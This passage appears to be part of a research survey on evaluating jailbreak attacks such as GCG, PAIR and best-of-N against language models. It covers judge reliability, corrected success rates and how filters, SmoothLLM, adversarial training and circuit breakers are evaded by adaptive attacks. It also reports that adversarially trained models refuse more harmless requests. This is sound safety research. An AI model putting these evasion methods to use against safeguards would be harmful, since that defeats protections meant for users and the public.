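Chao and colleagues compared six judges before running PAIR. They collected 100 pairs of prompts and replies based on AdvBench, and three experts labelled each pair. The experts agreed 95% of the time, and Chao and colleagues treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

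| Judge | Type | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted model | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | Trained classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule from the GCG paper | Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted model | 74% | 7% | 51% |
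| BERT | Trained classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but the researchers chose Llama Guard, partly because anyone can download it to repeat the experiment. They also would rather underestimate the success rate than count harmless replies as jailbreaks. According to the paper, Llama Guard had the lowest false-positive rate, but the paper's table lists a lower rate for BERT. BERT would still have been a poor choice because it missed nearly three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

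The test was too small to separate the best judges on false positives. The percentages fit a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 harmless replies, so Llama Guard wrongly flagged four harmless replies and BERT two. Llama Guard's actual false positive rate on replies like these could be from about 2% to 17%.

Evaluators usually check the other judges against human readers, but human labelling is expensive. In another study, described below, researchers spent $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 per reply. At that price, labelling all the replies from 10,000 best-of-N attempts at each of 159 requests would cost about $2.9 million. People also need a definition of success, and a team with a stricter one than Hughes and colleagues could report a lower success rate for the same replies.

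### Scoring how useful a reply is

A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague reply and a detailed one alike. StrongREJECT, the judge in the 512-reply comparison, gives a graded score instead. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, define it as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is, and the software converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. If the chatbot gives a pancake recipe that rates 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing, these become 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.625. The cheerful remark about Sunday would score close to zero, even though it isn't a refusal.

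One version of StrongREJECT gives these instructions to a general-purpose model. The other is a small model that researchers can run on their own hardware. It was fine-tuned on about 15,000 replies that the first version had scored.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with the human labels on the 1,361 replies. The replies came from four models and 17 kinds of jailbreak, including handwritten prompts and translations into less common languages. On a scale of 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high on average. HarmBench's classifier and the prompted version of StrongREJECT were each 0.01 too high. The researchers also ranked the jailbreaks by effectiveness on GPT-3.5. The ranking from refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the less effective jailbreaks first. The correlation was 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier and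 0.85 for the prompted StrongREJECT.

An evaluator still has to choose a threshold to turn these scores into an attack success rate. The pancake recipe's score of 0.625 counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5 but a failure if it is 0.8. The comparison by Limbach and colleagues showed that this choice can change which attack looks best.

They also propose averaging the success rate over every threshold and every number of attempts up to the limit, which avoids relying on a single threshold. Suppose one attack gets four replies that each score 0.49, and another gets one reply that scores 0.51 and three that score zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the first attack fails and the second succeeds. The averaged measure gives the first 0.49 and the second 0.32. This measure is less sensitive to small differences in score, but it still depends on the judge's accuracy and is harder to interpret than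 "the share of behaviours broken".

### How false positives accumulate

One flagged reply is enough for a success, so every further attempt is another chance for a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^N

after N harmless replies. For a judge that is wrong once in 1,000 times, this is 0.1% after one reply, 9% after 90 and 63% after 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, almost every behaviour would look broken even if the model had never given a harmful reply. The problem is therefore much worse for best-of-N than for PAIR, with its usual limit of 90 calls, or for GCG when the evaluator checks one reply at the end.

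The value of f depends heavily on the replies. At Llama Guard's measured rate of 7%, the formula predicts that PAIR would be wrongly counted as successful on more than 99% of behaviours within 90 calls. Yet PAIR's success rate on Claude 2 was 0%, so Llama Guard flagged none of about 9,000 replies. Plain refusals are evidently easy to recognise. The difficult cases are replies that engage with the request but contain nothing harmful.

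Best-of-N produces many such replies, because the model may try to decipher the misspelled text instead of answering it. Hughes and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o, flagged replies that merely restated the request, were too short to be useful, switched to another language or discussed what the message might mean. They made the attack continue until a flagged reply was longer than 50 words and differed from the request by more than eight words. They also excluded replies containing phrases that models often used when trying to decode a message.

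The researchers then read the flagged replies themselves and removed the remaining false successes. The attack did not resume on the behaviours where these occurred, so the reported rates could be lower than it would have achieved with all the attempts allowed.

### How often are flagged replies harmful?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the replies that attacks tend to produce. The researchers attacked four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 100 behaviours from HarmBench. They used GCG, the version of GCG that rewards harmful replies, PAIR, best-of-N and repeated plain requests. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5.

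The labellers considered only 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% for these and 22% for the 5,205 harmless replies, but the counts show that the percentages are swapped.) The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their decisions.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. One judge, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking harmful replies from Llama above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

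Combining several judges did not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three all misjudged.

These results seem to contradict the close agreement with people that Souly and colleagues found, but the two studies used different samples. Schwinn and colleagues included only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that judges easily recognise. A judge's flags are also less reliable when harmful replies are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a judge catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It classifies about 99.5% of the replies correctly, but only 17% of the roughly 60 replies it flags are harmful.

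The "coin flip" in the paper's title therefore describes how judges perform on the difficult replies that the study examined, not on all replies. But the reported success rate depends on those difficult replies, because plain refusals never count as successes.

### Correcting the success rate

A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are actually harmful. Researchers can estimate it by having people label a sample of the flagged replies, then use it to correct the attack success rate. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied the success rate by the precision. In one of their comparisons, this moved best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

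Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision is reasonable if each success depends on a single flagged reply, but the result can be too low if there are several. If an attack has a success rate of 80% and the judge's precision is 25%, multiplying gives 20%. But if each apparently broken behaviour had ten flagged replies, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 94%, and the corrected success rate would be 75%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

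Limbach and colleagues use a correction that takes the number of flagged replies into account:

corrected ASR = average over behaviours of [1 − (1 − precision)^K],

where K is the number of flagged replies for that behaviour. With a precision of 50%, four behaviours with 0, 1, 2 and 10 flagged replies contribute 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999. The corrected success rate is 56%, compared with 75% before the correction.

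The formula assumes that each flagged reply's chance of being harmful is independent of the other flagged replies for the same behaviour, which is often doubtful. If a judge mistakes a harmless story about a kitchen for a recipe, it will probably make the same mistake with ten similar stories. In the extreme case, either all the flagged replies for a behaviour are harmful or none are. If both were equally likely, the expected success rate in the example would be 37.5%, far below the formula's 56%. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and that precision may vary between behaviours. The correction also ignores any harmful replies that the judge failed to flag.

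Their largest measured overestimate was 213%, for Inpainting, an attack that uses a diffusion language model to write prompts, on the version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers. The attack's success rate was 36.7% (22 of 60 behaviours) according to StrongREJECT, but 11.7% (7 of 60) according to human labels. The attack had produced only 65 flagged replies, so the team didn't need the formula. One of the researchers labelled them all without knowing which attack or defence had produced each reply. This was the most extreme case, and it involved few behaviours and one person's judgement, so it is not a typical correction for GCG, PAIR or best-of-N.

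Evaluators can also choose behaviours that are easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues selected 41 of their 100 behaviours for a smaller benchmark called ReliableBench, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The judges still make many errors, and the selection changes what the test covers, because subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence but no less important.

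### A harmful reply can still be useless

Even a reply that people label harmful may not help an attacker. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, like HarmBench's classifier, judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its answer would work. An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found that the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

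The StrongREJECT researchers suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent the results to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered the plain requests, so any fall in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They then applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. PAIR still had one of the highest StrongREJECT scores when the researchers used it on safety-trained models.

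It is hard to tell how good a harmful answer is without expert knowledge. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by making models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers. In one experiment, an instruction made Llama 3.1 70B refuse more than 99% of school mathematics problems. The researchers then jailbroke the model and checked its answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

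(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy,

and count only questions that the jailbroken model answered. With PAIR, the tax on the school problems was as high as 91%. Llama normally solved 94% of them, so a loss of that size would leave it solving about 8%. PAIR rewrites the request, which may change the problem or distract the model from it. By contrast, many-shot jailbreaking caused little loss.

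Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. On the school problems, GCG and Tree of Attacks had similar success rates but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Evaluators who checked only whether the model answered would have rated the two attacks about equally effective.

The researchers also tested a commercial model's existing safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful, for example by asking about bombs instead of apples, until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them. To check that the unusual wording wasn't the problem, they made similar versions about unicorns and other harmless subjects. PAIR got Claude to answer more than 99% of the harmful-sounding problems. The largest loss of accuracy from any jailbreak was 26%, far less than the largest loss PAIR caused on Llama.

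More recent models can lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible. GCG suffixes caused almost no loss on any model. GCG leaves the question unchanged, so a model can answer it normally if it ignores the suffix. The study measured the quality of answers separately from whether a jailbreak worked, so this result does not show that the suffixes would overcome these models' refusals.

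Performance losses were greater on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, selected jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even for a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models did not have a lower jailbreak tax, but they used different jailbreaks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study, 19 disguised the request with a cipher, and the more capable Claude models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. None of the 28 needed a language model to write the prompt. The study therefore did not test PAIR, and we can't tell from it whether newer models still lose as much accuracy when PAIR rewrites the question.

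## Does a defence that stops these attacks stop others?

Many defences exploit a weakness in one kind of attack. For example, a filter can catch GCG's suffixes because they look like gibberish, but it would let PAIR's readable prompts through. A defence that brings one attack's success rate close to zero may therefore still fail against an attack without that weakness.

### Filtering out gibberish

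A perplexity filter measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)].

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 to the three tokens of a short prompt, the prompt's perplexity is about 3. With probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, which would be more typical of gibberish, it is about 2,150. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

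Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt on five open models, but it also blocked about 6% of harmless instructions. A stricter version, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time, blocked about 9% of them.

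Jain and colleagues then tried to adapt GCG to the filter by adding perplexity to its loss, so that the search favoured natural-looking suffixes. As they gave perplexity more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of plain requests. A ten-token suffix was the best compromise, with a success rate of 52%, but only 32% of its prompts passed the stricter filter. They warned that better search methods might change this result. Researchers have since developed several, including the algorithms in *Claudini*, so the filter may be easier to evade now than in 2023.

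Best-of-N's misspellings should also raise a prompt's perplexity. But many ordinary users misspell words, and a threshold low enough to stop the attack might block their prompts too.

### Altering the prompt before the model reads it

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), relies on the fragility of GCG's suffixes. They found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of each incoming prompt, changes some characters in each copy and gets a reply to every one. A judge then decides which replies are jailbreaks. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless replies.

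The vote works well against prompts that rarely survive the changes. If each of ten altered copies has a 10% chance of still producing a jailbreak, a majority will do so only about once in 7,000 prompts. If each copy has an 80% chance, a majority will do so 97% of the time, so the vote makes the attack more reliable than a single copy would. PAIR's prompts are readable prose, which can survive a few spelling changes, so the defence works better against GCG than against PAIR.

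Chao and colleagues tested both defences with prompts that GCG and PAIR had found on undefended models. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and changed 10% of the characters in each copy. The GCG prompts used on the two GPT models had been found on Vicuna.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 88% | 81% | 39% |
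| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 40% | 25% |

On Vicuna, the perplexity filter stopped nearly all of GCG's prompts and few of PAIR's. It did much better against PAIR on GPT-3.5, for reasons the paper doesn't explain.

This was a static test, so PAIR's attacker model could not revise its prompts in response to a defended model's replies. If PAIR had attacked the defended models directly, it might have succeeded more often. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM's random changes prevented them from computing gradients through the defence, so they optimised suffixes against an approximation of it. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones, but a different adaptation might work.

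SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes using changes that preserve meaning instead, because character changes protect only moderately against PAIR and reduce ordinary performance.

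Altering prompts can even weaken refusals. Jain and colleagues tried splitting words into unusual tokens, which reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But it also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse requests split into the usual tokens. Best-of-N probably benefits from the same weakness. SmoothLLM's vote should still make best-of-N harder, since one harmful reply would no longer be enough, but Robey and colleagues couldn't test this because the attack didn't exist yet.

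### Training a model against GCG

A developer can also run an attack during training and teach the model to refuse the resulting prompts. This is adversarial training, and Mazeika and colleagues used it with GCG to produce a model called R2D2. GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce a single prompt, which was too slow for training, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved them gradually as the model changed. Each round of training had three steps:

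1. The software picked eight prompts from the pool and ran five steps of GCG on each against the current version of the model.
2. It adjusted the model to make GCG's target phrase less likely and a refusal more likely.
3. It trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

Every 50 rounds, the software reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The second step used two losses:

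away loss = −log[1 − p(target phrase | prompt)]

toward loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The away loss is 2.3 when the target phrase has a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The whole process took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Running GCG from scratch for every prompt would have taken about ten times as much computing time.

In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours against R2D2, the lowest rate for any model tested. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG. PAIR succeeded on 48% of behaviours and Tree of Attacks on 61%. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers might need to train against several different attacks.

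Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed that R2D2 was even more vulnerable than these figures suggest. They first tried a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search. This approach had worked on many other models, but it succeeded on only 12% of 50 AdvBench requests. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they tried a prompt with a different structure. It succeeded on 90% of the requests without random search and on 100% with it.

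The new prompt exploited a weakness of R2D2 that GCG could not reveal. It was not a stronger attack in general, since it was less effective on Llama-2. Andriushchenko and colleagues used different requests and a different judge from HarmBench, but these are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 6% to 100%. They concluded that even a large collection of static attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is.

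### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on the model's internal activity as it produces a harmful answer, so training them doesn't require examples of attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that this activity is much the same whichever attack prompted the answer. If so, a defence that disrupts this activity should also work against attacks nobody has invented yet.

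To train the model, the researchers compared its activations on harmful text with those of a frozen copy of the original. They minimised

max(0, cosine similarity between new and original activations).

The cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training pushes it towards zero, which leaves the model unable to continue the harmful answer coherently. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones.

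The table gives some of the researchers' results for versions of Mistral 7B. R2D2 comes from a different version of Mistral than the other two models, so the comparison is only approximate. An "embedding attack" directly alters the numbers that represent the tokens.

| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
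| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than circuit breakers did, but circuit breakers protected much better against PAIR and better preserved the quality of ordinary conversation. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%.

Later tests contradicted the claim of general protection. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack with a different optimiser and a more meaningful starting text. The attack's success rate rose to 57% on Mistral and 52% on Llama 3. When they also checked up to 20 replies per request during the attack, it reached 100% on both. They got these results without tuning any settings.

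An embedding attack needs the model's weights, so Schwinn and Geisler consider it unrealistic for closed models. They recommend it as a check on the evaluation. An attacker who can freely change the numbers inside a model should nearly always succeed, so a low success rate is a sign that the attack isn't working properly. But best-of-N doesn't need the weights, and it succeeded on about half of the behaviours when tested on the Llama 3 version.

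### Training against changes inside the model

Continuous adversarial training uses embedding attacks to make adversarial training cheaper. GCG has to search for whole tokens, but the numbers that represent tokens inside a model can change by any amount, so gradients quickly find harmful changes. In each round, the software looks for a change δ that maximises

log p(harmful reply | prompt + δ) − log p(refusal | prompt + δ),

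and then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity. Latent adversarial training is similar but changes the activations in the model's later layers.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that these methods still leave a gap because they start from a small, fixed set of prompts. A model can learn to resist almost any small change to those prompts and still answer a request written in the past tense or another language. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), widens the range of prompts by giving a diffusion language model the opening of a harmful answer and having it generate requests that might have come before it. DAT then applies continuous adversarial training to the 16 most effective of 1,000 such prompts for each behaviour.

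The researchers compared DAT with earlier defences on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. They allowed best-of-N 1,000 attempts, PAIR one stream of 20 rounds, and Inpainting, which writes prompts with a diffusion model, 1,024 prompts. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" also includes repeating the plain request 1,000 times. The last column comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. MixAT combines continuous adversarial training with attacks such as GCG.

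| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
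| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Inpainting succeeded on 88% of behaviours against Llama 3 with continuous adversarial training, while GCG, PAIR and best-of-N each had a success rate of at most 13%. An evaluator who ran only those three attacks would have concluded that the training made the model very robust. Running only GCG and PAIR would also have missed the weakness of circuit breakers against best-of-N.

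The low figures for best-of-N are probably more reliable than the high ones for Inpainting. Hu and colleagues counted any reply that scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT as a success, and this judge often flags harmless replies. When Limbach and colleagues checked Inpainting's apparent successes against circuit breakers by hand, about two-thirds were false positives, so the 92% in the table could be much too high. False positives can't explain the score of zero for best-of-N against continuous adversarial training, where the judge flagged none of 100,000 replies.

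DAT did no better than continuous adversarial training against the three attacks as a group. Its advantage came from its results against Inpainting, an attack that generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training does. R2D2's low score against GCG had a similar explanation. Hu and colleagues tested DAT on behaviours that weren't used in training, so its resistance to diffusion-generated prompts did extend to new behaviours. But they didn't report an attack designed to break DAT, and such an attack might succeed, as Andriushchenko and colleagues' did against R2D2.

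The paper offers a mathematical argument that DAT should generalise. It defines the model's risk as the average loss under the worst small change to each prompt. If the loss is never larger than M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by ε on average (measured by total variation, which runs from 0 to 1), then

|risk on real prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε.

With an M of 1 and an ε of 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. The theorem assumes a value for ε and doesn't show that ε is small for any actual diffusion model. The theorem also concerns prompts that naturally lead to harmful answers, and an attacker may choose very unnatural ones.

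Experiments partly supported the argument. Using 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts, the rate was 61%, so the benefit depended on the prompts' quality as well as their number. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 93% after continuous adversarial training.

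All the adversarially trained models became less helpful. After DAT, Llama answered 46% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 66%, and some of its robustness may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Circuit breakers seem to avoid this problem, but their training data included XSTest. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who measured only knowledge would miss the loss of helpfulness.

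Other recent tests have used narrower sets of attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) used GCG, PAIR and four other attacks, but not best-of-N. It ran GCG with 64 candidates per step instead of the usual 512. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) used a version of GCG adapted to its new detector, but its target models were Llama-2 and Vicuna, both from 2023.

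### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether published defences survive adaptive attacks. They chose an attack for each of twelve defences and checked the successes by hand. The attacks used reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients or human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Only two of the defences, circuit breakers and RPO, were intended mainly to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised protective instruction to the prompt. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and 98% of the time against RPO.

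The other ten defences were for prompt injection. They included special instructions, additional training, filters and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. The automated attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, a filter, but still worked 71% of the time. The twelve defences did not include latent or continuous adversarial training, so these results don't show how well those methods would withstand similar attacks.

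More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences against prompt injection. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the participants with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%. The participants' 100% success rate shows that a successful attack existed in each scenario, but not how likely a typical participant was to find one.

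Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing against a fixed collection of attacks gives a false sense of security, and that the defences these attacks rarely beat are often among the easiest to break with new ones. They think automated adaptive attacks are useful but still less reliable than skilled people, and recommend that anyone who proposes a defence spend time trying to break it by hand. They also warn that attacks can exploit an automated judge's mistakes.

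Adapting GCG to a defence can change the result. In a more recent case, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) adapted it to JBShield, which looks inside the model for one sign that a request is harmful and another that it is a jailbreak. The resulting suffixes always triggered the jailbreak sign, but in one setting they never triggered the harmfulness sign, and the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time. When JBShield also intervened in the model's processing, the attack still succeeded between 23.5% and 28.9% of the time across a range of settings.

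### Does a defence have to stop every attacker?

Jain and colleagues argue that resisting an attacker who knows everything about a defence is too high a standard for most purposes, since commercial providers can keep their models and filters secret. An attacker who has the model's weights could remove its refusals by further training and would not need a jailbreak. Like Ehghaghi and colleagues, the researchers see value in a defence that only increases the resources an attack needs.

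By this standard, the 100% success rate of the embedding attack on circuit breakers matters little for a closed model. But R2D2 and circuit breakers also failed against attackers with limited resources. The new prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote worked on 90% of requests to R2D2 without any search. Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of behaviours against the model with circuit breakers in 1,000 attempts, using only random changes and the model's replies.

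Making one attack more expensive also doesn't help much if the attacker can switch to another. Suppose a jailbreak costs $5 with GCG and 10 cents with PAIR, and a filter raises these costs to $5,000 and 12 cents. GCG is now a thousand times more expensive, but an attacker who uses PAIR pays only 2 cents more. The filter's benefit depends on how much it raises the cost of the cheapest attack that works, and a test with GCG alone can't measure that.

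Keeping a defence's design secret may offer some protection, but evidence suggests it can be slight. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction to detect prompt injection. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without details of MELON's design and 95% of the time with full details.

The computation a defence requires also matters. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find a suffix, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to defend against it. But SmoothLLM has to run several copies of every prompt, including those from ordinary users. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack and the defence makes ten copies of each prompt, the provider runs the model a million times for every attack.

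Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers, but combining several filters did not stop their adaptive attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes two earlier comparisons, one with 19 attacks and the other with nine, in which no single defence was best overall. A provider might still combine defences to cover different weaknesses, as long as the combination doesn't block too many harmless requests.

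Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, so their tests don't show how much protection a defence gives against an attacker with a limited budget. To measure this, an evaluator would have to adapt the attack to each defence and report its success rate as the budget increases.

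## What do the scores say about models in public use?

HarmBench and JailbreakBench test a model on its own, but someone who tries to misuse ChatGPT or Claude also has to get past the service built around the model. The company keeps the weights private, adds its own system prompt, screens messages, limits how quickly customers can send them and may close accounts that look suspicious. These measures hinder the three attacks to different degrees.

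| Condition | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | The suffix has to come from another model | Little effect | Little effect |
| Unknown system prompt | The search uses the wrong surrounding text | Revision can compensate | Little effect |
| Filter on prompts | Gibberish stands out | Readable prose may pass | Misspellings may stand out |
| Filter on replies | Can block any harmful reply | Can block any harmful reply | Can block any harmful reply |
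| Rate limits and suspensions | Small effect, since the search runs elsewhere | Up to 90 suspicious prompts per behaviour | Often hundreds or thousands of prompts |
| Model updates | Old suffixes may fail | Saved prompts may fail, but a new search can adapt | Little effect, since each attack starts afresh |

A filter on replies affects all three attacks because each has to produce a harmful reply, whatever the prompt looks like. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues added PolyGuard to Qwen2.5-7B. PolyGuard is a classifier that reads both the prompt and the reply and replaces harmful output with a fixed refusal. Best-of-N's success rate fell from 50% to 10%, and standard PAIR's from 60% to 8%. The fixed refusal may also have hurt PAIR by giving its attacker model nothing to learn from. The researchers treated GCG as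 inapplicable because gradients can't pass through the combined system. An attacker could still optimise a suffix against Qwen alone and submit it, but the search would not account for the classifier.

Updates make it hard to know which model a score describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It covers that August's updates and distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that were in use at the same time. Paying ChatGPT users got the August version, while the coding product Codex still ran the July version. A score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore ambiguous without a date and a product.

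### Models that anyone can download

None of these conditions protects an open-weight model. An attacker who downloads it can compute gradients, leave out the filters and make as many attempts as the hardware allows. The developer can't suspend the attacker or update the downloaded copy. GCG can therefore still be used against the model even if the developer's hosted version is well guarded.

An attacker who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals instead of jailbreaking it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) wrote attack prompts with two open Qwen models whose refusals had already been removed.

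In their standard forms, GCG, PAIR and best-of-N all put the whole attack into one message, so a low score from them is little evidence of how a model handles attacks in longer conversations. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study by Cisco's researchers, tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message.

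### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names none of the three attacks in its jailbreak or safeguard tests. OpenAI's cards used to include a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on it, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, according to Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. The tests in the GPT-6 card instead use prompts written by attacker models, including GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically to attack. This approach is closer to PAIR than to the other two methods, although the first of the card's two jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of prompts.

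The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper than Astra.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
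| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

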